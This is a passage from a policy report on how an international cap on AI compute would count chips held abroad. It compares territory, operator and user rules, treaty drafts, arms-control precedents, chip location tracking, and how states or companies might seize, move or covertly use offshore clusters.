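| Control, broad | 188,000 (all three sites) | 82,000 (Johor) | 0 | 82,000 (Johor) |

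The broad control rule counts 188,000 chips as 270,000 because both countries count the cluster that ByteDance rents. The United States has some legal power over that cluster, since American export law applies to Nvidia chips everywhere, and China has power over ByteDance. The narrow version avoids double counting in these examples but not in every case. If Oracle ran the Johor cluster, both countries would count it, because an American company would run the machines and a Chinese company would choose the work.

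If Malaysia and the UAE also joined the treaty, the territory rule would assign 82,000 chips to Malaysia and 106,000 to the UAE, leaving none uncounted. Under the broad control rule, each chip would count toward at least two states' caps, because each host has jurisdiction over its own territory. Under the narrow control rule, each chip would count toward two states' caps, except the 13,000 that Microsoft both runs and uses itself.

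A treaty could prevent gaps and double counts by ranking states' claims to each chip. A chip might count toward the cap of the user's home state if that state is a member, otherwise toward that of the operator's home state, and otherwise toward that of the host state. In the examples, this ranking assigns 106,000 chips to the United States and 82,000 to China. But inspectors would have to establish who uses each chip before they could apply it.

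Public information would support some of these rules much better than others. *How to Catch a GPU* cites work by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to a company that owned them. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covered only 15% of the chips. Inspectors with legal powers could locate far more of them, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could verify from public sources. The chips' users would still be the hardest to identify.

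### How companies would respond to each rule

A cap that counted only chips within a country's territory would encourage both countries' companies to put chips abroad. Once the United States reached its limit, an American company could build its next cluster in Abu Dhabi and still have full use of it. Chinese companies would try to rent more compute in Johor, Malaysia, though the US government could refuse export licenses for the chips.

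Under an operator rule, Microsoft could sell its 26,000 chips to G42 and lease them back the same day. The American total would fall by 26,000, even though Microsoft would still be using the chips. A test of ultimate ownership, like the one in American export rules, would still count the chips as American after a sale to Microsoft's own subsidiary, but not after a genuine sale to an Emirati company. Chinese companies would have little to change, because they already rent most of the chips they use abroad. The operator rule would also give Washington a reason to oppose G42's plan to become an American company, because the change would add 80,000 chips to the American total without moving any of them.

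A rule that counts compute toward the user's country would give developers a reason to hide who the user is. A Chinese developer could rent compute through a Malaysian company with local directors, as one did in 2025, or pay a foreign company to train the model for it. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that only two of the eight proposals it compares would require compute providers to check who their customers are, while seven include a registry of chip locations.

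The treaty would also have to say how long a company must use a chip before it counts. Suppose it uses a quarterly average. ByteDance rents the whole Johor cluster for 36 days, long enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and gives it up for the other 54. Its average is

82,000 × 36 ÷ 90 = 32,800 H100-equivalents.

China would therefore have carried out the run while using only 40% of the allowance the cluster would normally take. Counting each company's highest use in the quarter would close that loophole, but China would then have to count the same machines twice if Alibaba took them over after ByteDance left.

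A rule that counts compute toward the cap of the country that controls it would mostly change how rental contracts are written. A Chinese tenant could give its Malaysian landlord the formal right to approve large jobs, then argue that Malaysia controls the cluster. Inspectors would have to find out whether the landlord had ever refused a job.

### What the published proposals say

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, contains one of the most detailed draft treaties. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP rather than setting national quotas, so it has no clause counting chips abroad toward a national total. Under Article IV, each member agrees to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct training runs above these thresholds".

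The draft does not define "jurisdiction". If the word covers companies as well as territory, China would have to stop ByteDance from starting a forbidden run in Johor even if Malaysia had not joined. If it covers only territory, no country would have that duty. Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond a country's borders, but a treaty should not leave such an important point to inference.

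Article V comes closest to a rule on holdings. Each member must place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents "within their jurisdiction" in a declared facility and update a register of these clusters every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and network connections. It does not have to include the owner or the tenant, so it would support a cap that counts chips by location but not one that counts them by user. Members must also give 14 days' notice before transferring chips, but it is unclear whether a new lease counts as a transfer if the chips don't move.

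For rented chips, the inspection rules would matter more than the register. A training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. If Malaysia joined, ByteDance would need an American inspector's consent to train even a medium-sized model in Johor, and an American laboratory in Abu Dhabi would need consent from a Chinese inspector.

The MIRI draft tries to keep AI chips away from states outside the agreement. Article I allows only members to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips, and Article VI sets a presumption against selling chips to anyone else. Malaysia and the UAE would have to join to keep adding chips, but Article VI would not remove the chips they already have.

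Companies from non-member states could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor the work. The commentary says members could instead ban such rentals. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the MIRI draft as the only one of its eight proposals that restricts cloud access for non-members, but this overstates the draft, which only mentions a ban as an option.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the opposite case, in which a host outside an agreement rents its chips to a member. They propose general remedies, such as using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries, but no rule for assigning the rented chips to a state.

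The system of declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would make such a rule easier to apply. Companies would declare the large clusters they own and, separately, the work they do on large clusters. Inspectors could compare a Malaysian company's declaration of ownership with ByteDance's declaration of use to find omissions in either. The proposal also treats chips at many sites as one cluster if a single entity controls them, so a tenant could not escape scrutiny by spreading its rentals across several countries.

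One proposal is to use reports to settle who is to blame for a violation. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice a forbidden run before international inspectors do. The tenant may be responsible if the host reports the run, but a host that stays silent may be complicit. This seems reasonable when the host has good information, but Malaysia's government has admitted that it does not know who imports its AI chips, so its failure to report a run would be weak evidence of complicity.

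*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the location of chips as more important than who owns or uses them. Inspectors need access to the building regardless of who rents the machines, and having fewer host countries means fewer governments have to cooperate. The paper proposes a registry of each chip's owner and location, which Scher and Thiergart think a regulator could set up within a year. The argument for location is convincing for inspections, but it does not settle which country's cap the chips count toward. Malaysia, for example, can let inspectors into a building without agreeing to count the chips inside toward its own cap.

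Earlier and broader proposals also leave aside the question of whether offshore compute counts, or focus on other mechanisms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows principles from nuclear and chemical arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews later ideas, including a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "pause button" that would combine limits on FLOP with chip registries and licenses that chips need to keep working.

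### Arms-control rules for material and weapons abroad

Nuclear safeguards use a broad control rule. The NPT requires inspections of nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful activities, whether these are on its territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". A country therefore cannot escape inspection by moving its enrichment plant to a neighboring country. The MIRI draft quotes a similar provision in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers inspections "in the territory or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of a member.

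Overlap does little harm in these treaties because they prohibit an activity or subject it to inspection, rather than divide up an allowance. If two states must both report the same uranium, inspectors receive two reports. Counting the same chips toward two states' quotas, however, forces each state to give up other chips to make room for them.

Under the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a country that exports uranium remains responsible for it until the importing country takes over, which must happen no later than the material's arrival. A compute treaty could apply the same rule to leases. Malaysia would remain responsible for the Johor cluster until China accepted responsibility in a register, and the operator could not open ByteDance's account before then.

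The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and divided the allowances among states. Each weapon counted toward the allowance of the state whose forces held it, so an American tank in Germany used up part of the American allowance, while one in Texas did not count because it was outside the treaty area. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. A rule that counted chips by territory would encourage similar relocation, but companies could keep using the relocated chips remotely.

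A 1999 revision of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe would have given each country two ceilings, one for its own forces' weapons and one for all weapons on its soil, including foreign ones. It never took effect, because NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. The Johor cluster could likewise count toward both a Chinese user ceiling and a Malaysian territorial ceiling. This double counting would be deliberate and harmless, because the Chinese ceiling would limit what Chinese developers could train, while the Malaysian one would limit how much compute outsiders could gather in Malaysia.

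The United States and Russia avoided the problem in their 2010 New START treaty by promising to base the strategic weapons covered by the treaty only on their own territory. A similar rule for AI chips would make counting easy, but Microsoft would have to leave the UAE and ByteDance would have to leave Johor. The rule would also put more chips where no foreign operator or host could switch them off.

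A government can accept inspections without formally joining a treaty. Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. MIRI's team suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan in an AI agreement, and the same model could suit Malaysia.

These comparisons break down over time. Under the European treaty, governments exchanged full inventories once a year, and weapons could cross the area for up to seven days without counting. Those rules worked because an army needs days or weeks to move a tank division and its crews. A cloud operator can give a cluster to a new customer in minutes, and in seven days the Johor cluster could perform

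82,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 20 times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a single run. An annual inventory might show the correct number of chips and still miss the run.

Nuclear inspectors also have physical evidence that chip inspectors lack. They can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which may reveal that material is missing or altered after a diversion. A chip looks the same after a forbidden run as it did before, and the finished model may already be in another country. A user rule would therefore need continuous records of who used the machines and for how long.

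### What Washington and Beijing would probably want

The United States and China are not negotiating a cap, so their preferences can only be inferred from their interests, which depend partly on how a treaty would set the allowances.

If both countries had to stay below a fixed amount of compute, a territory rule would appeal to Washington. American companies probably control more chips abroad than Chinese companies rent, so the rule would leave more American than Chinese compute uncounted. Washington could also use export controls to cut off much of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing would have good reason to refuse, and some members of Congress would object to a treaty that did not count Chinese rentals.

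Washington would probably find a user rule easier to defend. Under that rule, every chip that ByteDance and Tencent rent would count toward China's cap, while chips that American cloud companies rent to foreigners would not count toward the American cap. American officials already have a basis for it in the November 2026 rule on remote access, which classifies a subsidiary by its ultimate parent.

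Beijing would probably prefer an operator rule, because American companies operate far more data center capacity abroad than Chinese companies do. The rule would count Oracle's Johor cluster toward the American cap even while ByteDance used it. Under a user rule, Beijing would probably ask for chips that Washington can cut off to count for less.

If the United States claims power under its export law over every Nvidia chip in Malaysia, Chinese negotiators might ask why those chips should not count toward the American cap. Washington would answer that the power to forbid a chip's use is different from the ability to use it. That answer is sound for breakout, since an export order can stop ByteDance's training run but cannot make the cluster train an American model. Giving it would still commit Washington to a narrow definition of control.

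A freeze at existing levels would reverse some of these preferences, because each country would want a high starting count. The Institute for Progress's forecast for the end of 2026 implies about 3.5 million H100-equivalents in China and 1.1 million rented abroad. A user rule would therefore set China's allowance at 4.6 million, while a territory rule would set it at 3.5 million. Under the user rule, if Chinese companies later lost the rented chips, China could replace them with 1.1 million at home. American negotiators who wanted a user rule under a fixed limit might therefore oppose it under a freeze, unless the allowance for rented chips expired with the leases.

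Preferences could also change as the November rule takes effect. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented compute, Beijing could accept a user rule without giving up much, and ask for something in return. It would like an operator rule less if Chinese companies began running large clusters of Chinese-made chips abroad.

### Capping training runs instead of holdings

A cap on training runs avoids most of this accounting, because a forbidden run breaks the rule no matter who owns the chips. If ByteDance starts one in Johor, China has a duty to stop its company, and Malaysia has a duty to stop the work on its soil if it has joined, and it does no harm if both act.

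The MIRI draft relies on this kind of overlap in its separate rules on AI research, which bar members from hosting, funding or providing chips for prohibited research. In the commentary's example, a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third, and all three states are responsible for their part. The same approach would suit a training run spread over several countries. Each host would have a duty to stop its share, and the ceiling would apply to the run's total FLOP.

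The drawback is that inspectors must know what the chips are doing, which is much harder than counting them. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator records all the work on its chips. Inspectors then rerun a sample of that work on a cluster that both governments trust, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The Johor cluster supplies about 718 million H100-equivalent chip-hours a year. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 90% of the year's hours to rule out such a run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the total, and the whole cluster could finish it in less than nine hours. Records good enough to enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP could easily fail to reveal a violation of a 10^24 cap.

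Much of the technology for closer monitoring is unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that chips cannot yet measure their own work reliably enough for a treaty, and that cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model is not ready either. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run, but they expect determined states to get around monitoring on or next to the chips until researchers solve several open problems. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection could start much sooner. For offshore sites, whistleblower protection would have to cover the operator's employees in Malaysia as well as the tenant's engineers in China.

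A more serious objection is that a cap on runs leaves the hardware in place. A state could comply for years and then begin a forbidden run with millions of chips. MIRI's team acknowledges this weakness. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. With existing chips, it could finish a forbidden run in weeks. The team still prefers to keep the chips for permitted uses and rely on monitoring, with an optional limit on how many new chips factories may produce each year.

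A limit on the size of each cluster would slow a breakout without assigning chips to countries. If no connected cluster could exceed 20,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 146 days at a site of that size, whether the tenant was Chinese or American. Eight such sites training together could cut that to about 18 days if linking them caused no slowdown. The treaty would therefore have to treat linked sites as one cluster, as the MIRI draft does for chips "networked to perform workloads together", and inspectors would need to monitor the data lines between them.

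## Seizing offshore chips, moving them home or using them covertly

A chip abroad can count toward a country's cap even if that country could never use it in a breakout. To use offshore chips, a country would have to seize them, ship them home, or leave them in place and change what they run. Its chances depend mostly on who operates the chips, so they differ between the Johor cluster that ByteDance planned to rent, Microsoft's chips in the UAE, and G42's chips there.

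### What a host gains by taking over a data center

Seizing offshore chips is mainly an option for the host country, because neither the United States nor China can send its own police into a data center in Johor or Abu Dhabi. The host might want to stop a forbidden run or keep the compute for itself.

A host can stop a run by cutting the power. Without the operator's passwords, it could use the cluster only by erasing the machines and setting them up again, and it would lose the tenant's unfinished model.

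A seized cluster also needs replacement parts. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, most of them from hardware faults. A host with spare parts could keep the cluster running for weeks, but it would eventually need replacements that fall under American export rules.

The customers would probably leave as well. ByteDance would be unlikely to keep renting machines that Malaysia had taken from Aolani, so Malaysia would have to find its own uses for 36,000 B200s. The UAE would find this easier, since G42 already employs engineers who run large clusters and has its own AI projects.

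### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. American officials later warned the Dutch of further trouble unless Nexperia removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Jacobs in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*.

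On September 30, 2025, Dutch Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans intervened in Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing essential supplies in an emergency. He gained the final say over the company's decisions without nationalizing it. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) explains that he feared critical knowledge and production would leave Europe.

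Then, in October, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal acted separately under company law, suspending Zhang over claims of mismanagement and putting Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.

China responded that month by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which turns the company's wafers into finished chips. Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, and Nissan cut output at two factories. Beijing lifted the ban after Trump and Xi met in late October. In November, about seven weeks after intervening, Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026), although some headlines said he had handed Nexperia back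 to its owner.

By then the company had split. The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, and headquarters accused the unit of ignoring instructions. In July 2026, the Chinese and Dutch governments were still urging the companies to settle, and Wingtech warned of a loss for the first half of the year (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). The following month, a court in Dongguan, China, froze 2.14 billion yuan (about $330 million) of Nexperia's assets.

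On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for new investors, and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% since January, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

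More than a year after the intervention, each side controls roughly the operations on its own territory. The court-appointed officials run the business outside China and say that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost.

A seized data center would probably follow the same pattern, with the host keeping the building and losing whatever foreigners had supplied. It would be disrupted less than Nexperia in the first few weeks, because a cluster doesn't need regular deliveries of wafers. Seven weeks of control would be long enough for a 10^26 FLOP run on the Johor cluster if the staff cooperated. After a few years the host would be worse off than Nexperia, because few companies make chips that could replace an aging B200.

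China's reply to the Dutch also suggests how a home state might respond to a seizure. Beijing could not control the headquarters in Nijmegen, so it blocked exports of goods that carmakers needed. If Malaysia took over a Chinese-run data center, Beijing could block exports of parts that Malaysian factories need. If the UAE took Microsoft's chips, Washington could refuse further chips for Stargate UAE and reconsider its military protection of the country. Either threat would probably deter a host from seizing a cluster just for the compute.

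### Moving a liquid-cooled cluster home

The Johor cluster would fill 500 racks of 72 B200s. Each rack weighs about 1.36 metric tons and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the racks alone would weigh about 680 metric tons and draw roughly 60 megawatts. With crates, pumps and network equipment, the shipment might weigh 1,000 metric tons. A large cargo plane carrying 100 metric tons at a time could move that in ten flights.

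The times below are rough guesses for a big, experienced crew.

| Step | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down and pack | Save the files, drain the coolant, disconnect power, pipes and thousands of cables, crate the racks | 10–20 days |
| Ship by air | Truck the crates to the airport, clear customs twice, fly about ten loads | 7–14 days |
| Install | Place the racks, connect power and cooling, test the pipes for leaks, lay the network | 15–30 days |
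| Test | Replace parts damaged on the way, check the network, restart the job | 7–14 days |
| **Total** | | **39–78 days** |

The installation time might be an overestimate. Nvidia reported in 2024 that xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. But those machines were new, and xAI had prepared the site for them. Sea freight would add perhaps a week from Johor to southern China, and about a month from the Gulf to the American east coast.

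The total assumes that an empty hall is ready at the destination. Its floor must bear more than two metric tons per square meter under each rack, and it needs pipes for liquid cooling and at least 60 megawatts of unused power. Without such a hall, the owner could wait about two years for an American grid connection. A government planning a breakout could keep a hall ready, but inspectors would ask why so much power was unused.

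Moving the chips makes little sense once a breakout has begun. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the Johor cluster takes 36 days if the chips stay in place. If the owner moves them first, the run ends 75 to 114 days after the decision to move. Relocation would be worthwhile only if the owner expected to lose the site or moved the chips long before breaking the cap.

ByteDance could not order the racks moved from Malaysia to China because Aolani would own them. The move would also require an American license and a Malaysian export permit. Microsoft owns its chips in the UAE, and American export rules don't restrict bringing them back to the United States, so the company would need only Emirati consent and a place to put them.

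Smugglers have moved restricted chips into China in smaller lots. On November 30, Gigabyte said the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A host would be unlikely to miss 500 racks leaving one building, though a single rack can be hidden in ordinary freight.

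### Checking where a chip is

Software can estimate a chip's location well enough to show that it has left the country. In the method with the most support, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

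Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

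A chip location verification system would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that it would need 100 to 500 servers worldwide, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the delay check cannot follow a chip that is switched off, so it gives little information during shipping and storage. IAPS suggests using the check to raise an alarm, then sending inspectors or asking for live video. A person with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract the key that identifies it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by features of its hardware instead. This method recognized up to 100% of chips in small tests, which is promising, but it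 is far from ready to track millions of chips.

To use Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, a data center operator installs a program that sends readings from its servers to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, according to NVIDIA (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could prove their chips' location in Commerce Department audits. It gave no starting date for the requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is probably about 1% of the world's AI chips or less.

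Accounts differ on what data Nvidia receives from the tool. TechCrunch, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the tool sends Nvidia no data directly and cannot find smuggled chips on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says only that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. Either way, the tool can confirm where an honest operator's chips are but not where a smuggler's are, because a smuggler would not install it.

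### The Chip Security Act and the missing off switch

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and lawmakers have rewritten it several times since. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a location check on covered chips within a year of enactment. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not require tracking technology and accepted some existing business practices instead, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

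In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed this year's defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

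The chip industry resisted the Act for more than a year. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that tracking would need completely new technology, would be easy to fool and would create security weaknesses, according to former staffers cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that the industry was opposing the worldwide use that would provide the proof it demanded.

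The technical objection is much weaker now that Nvidia requires its own customers to use a tracking tool. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, claims Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The commercial objection is stronger, because foreign customers may distrust chips that send information to Americans and switch to Huawei once it can supply enough of its own. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

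Knowing where a chip is does not let anyone turn it off. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* quotes Nvidia as saying in December 2025, "There is no kill switch." The Chip Security Act would not require one. Nvidia's security chief has argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers". A flaw in the switch might let an attacker disable computers at hospitals and banks, as well as those running a forbidden training run.

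In 2027, Foster plans to propose a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to check its license before connecting, so Washington could stop a Chinese tenant in Johor by letting the license lapse, even if the landlord and Malaysia refused to help. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a cap under which only the United States held that power, and it would have another reason to replace Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. The chips already in Malaysia might not support these license checks.

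### Changing the work and leaving the chips in place

A covert run on offshore chips requires only data and model weights to cross a border. The chips stay in place, so a location check would not reveal the run.

An American company that operates its own machines abroad could start a covert run with an internal instruction. Such companies routinely move work between sites, and NVIDIA recommends shifting jobs to underused chips. Google already tracks the location of AI chips across its data centers, according to Reuters' sources, so it should know what it has available and where. If Microsoft moved all other work off its roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE, they could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 11 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly four months, so a larger covert run would need several sites.

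A Chinese tenant can also change what it trains without asking anyone, but its landlord can end the lease. In April 2026, a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts, about as much power as the 500 racks in Johor would need, according to Tom's Hardware. A Chinese company that runs its own data center in Southeast Asia has no landlord operating the site, and its position is much like Microsoft's in the UAE.

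Electricity meter readings are the easiest evidence for a host to obtain. A large training run usually draws high and fairly steady power day and night for weeks, with sudden dips when thousands of chips pause together. Power use by chips that answer users tends to rise and fall with the time of day. A host could therefore see signs in the readings that a site had switched from serving customers to training. It could not use them to distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one of the same size, and some other large computing jobs draw power in a similar pattern.

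The operator sees far more, because software such as Fleet Intelligence records each chip's power use, activity and network connections. Those records help inspectors catch a tenant who is breaking the cap, but they help much less when the operator is breaking it. Inspectors would then have to rely on sample checks and staff interviews. Customers might also notice if the operator moved or delayed their jobs to make room.

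### Whether covert use favors the United States

The United States has a clear advantage over China in using offshore chips without anyone else's permission. In most of the American cases, one US company operates the chips and decides what runs on them, and its own government would be the one breaking the cap. Most Chinese compute abroad depends on foreign owners and operators, many of whom Washington can order to refuse service.

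It is less clear that it could do so secretly. A site in Abu Dhabi employs local technicians, guards and contractors, and some of them may report to the Emirati security services. The power company is Emirati, and in some cases so is the landlord. Inside the United States, a company could limit a secret project to staff with security clearances, and no foreign government would control the building or the electricity.

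Distance makes it somewhat easier for the company to hide what it runs, since engineers in Seattle can start a job in the UAE without telling the technicians who replace broken parts there. Those technicians would see busy machines, as usual. Foreign staff would probably notice an unusual change at the site before they could explain it, and a host country that depends on American protection might choose not to ask about it.

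The stronger reason to doubt the advantage is that American companies rarely need it. They probably have more than 80% of their compute in the United States, so a government that wanted to use chips secretly would start with those. Foreign sites would become more attractive if treaty inspectors watched American data centers closely but had no right to enter those in the UAE. Bringing the main host states into the inspection system would remove most of that attraction.

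The times in this table run from the decision until the machines stop running or start their new work. They are inferences from the cases above and don't include the training run.

| Action | Who could act | How fast | How visible | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a cluster to end a run | Host state | Hours to days | Obvious to everyone | Host's courts; home states through trade or military pressure |
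| Seize a cluster and put it to new use | Host state, with willing engineers | Weeks to months | Obvious to everyone | Operator, by withholding access and staff; United States, by withholding parts |
| Move a cluster to the United States | American owner | 6–11 weeks with a hall ready, about two years without | Hard for the host to miss | Host, by refusing to let the chips leave |
| Move a cluster to China | Owner, illegally unless Washington grants a license | 6–11 weeks with a hall ready | Hard to miss for a whole cluster, easy for one rack | Host's customs; United States, if it learns in time |
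| Reassign an American company's own machines | American operator | Hours to days | Low, unless customers or staff report it | US government; host, by cutting the power |
| Change the work on rented machines | Chinese tenant | Hours to days | Low from outside, higher for the operator | Operator, owner or host; United States, through the operator |
| Reassign a Chinese company's own machines | Chinese operator | Hours to days | Low, unless customers or staff report it | Host; Beijing; United States only slowly, by withholding parts |
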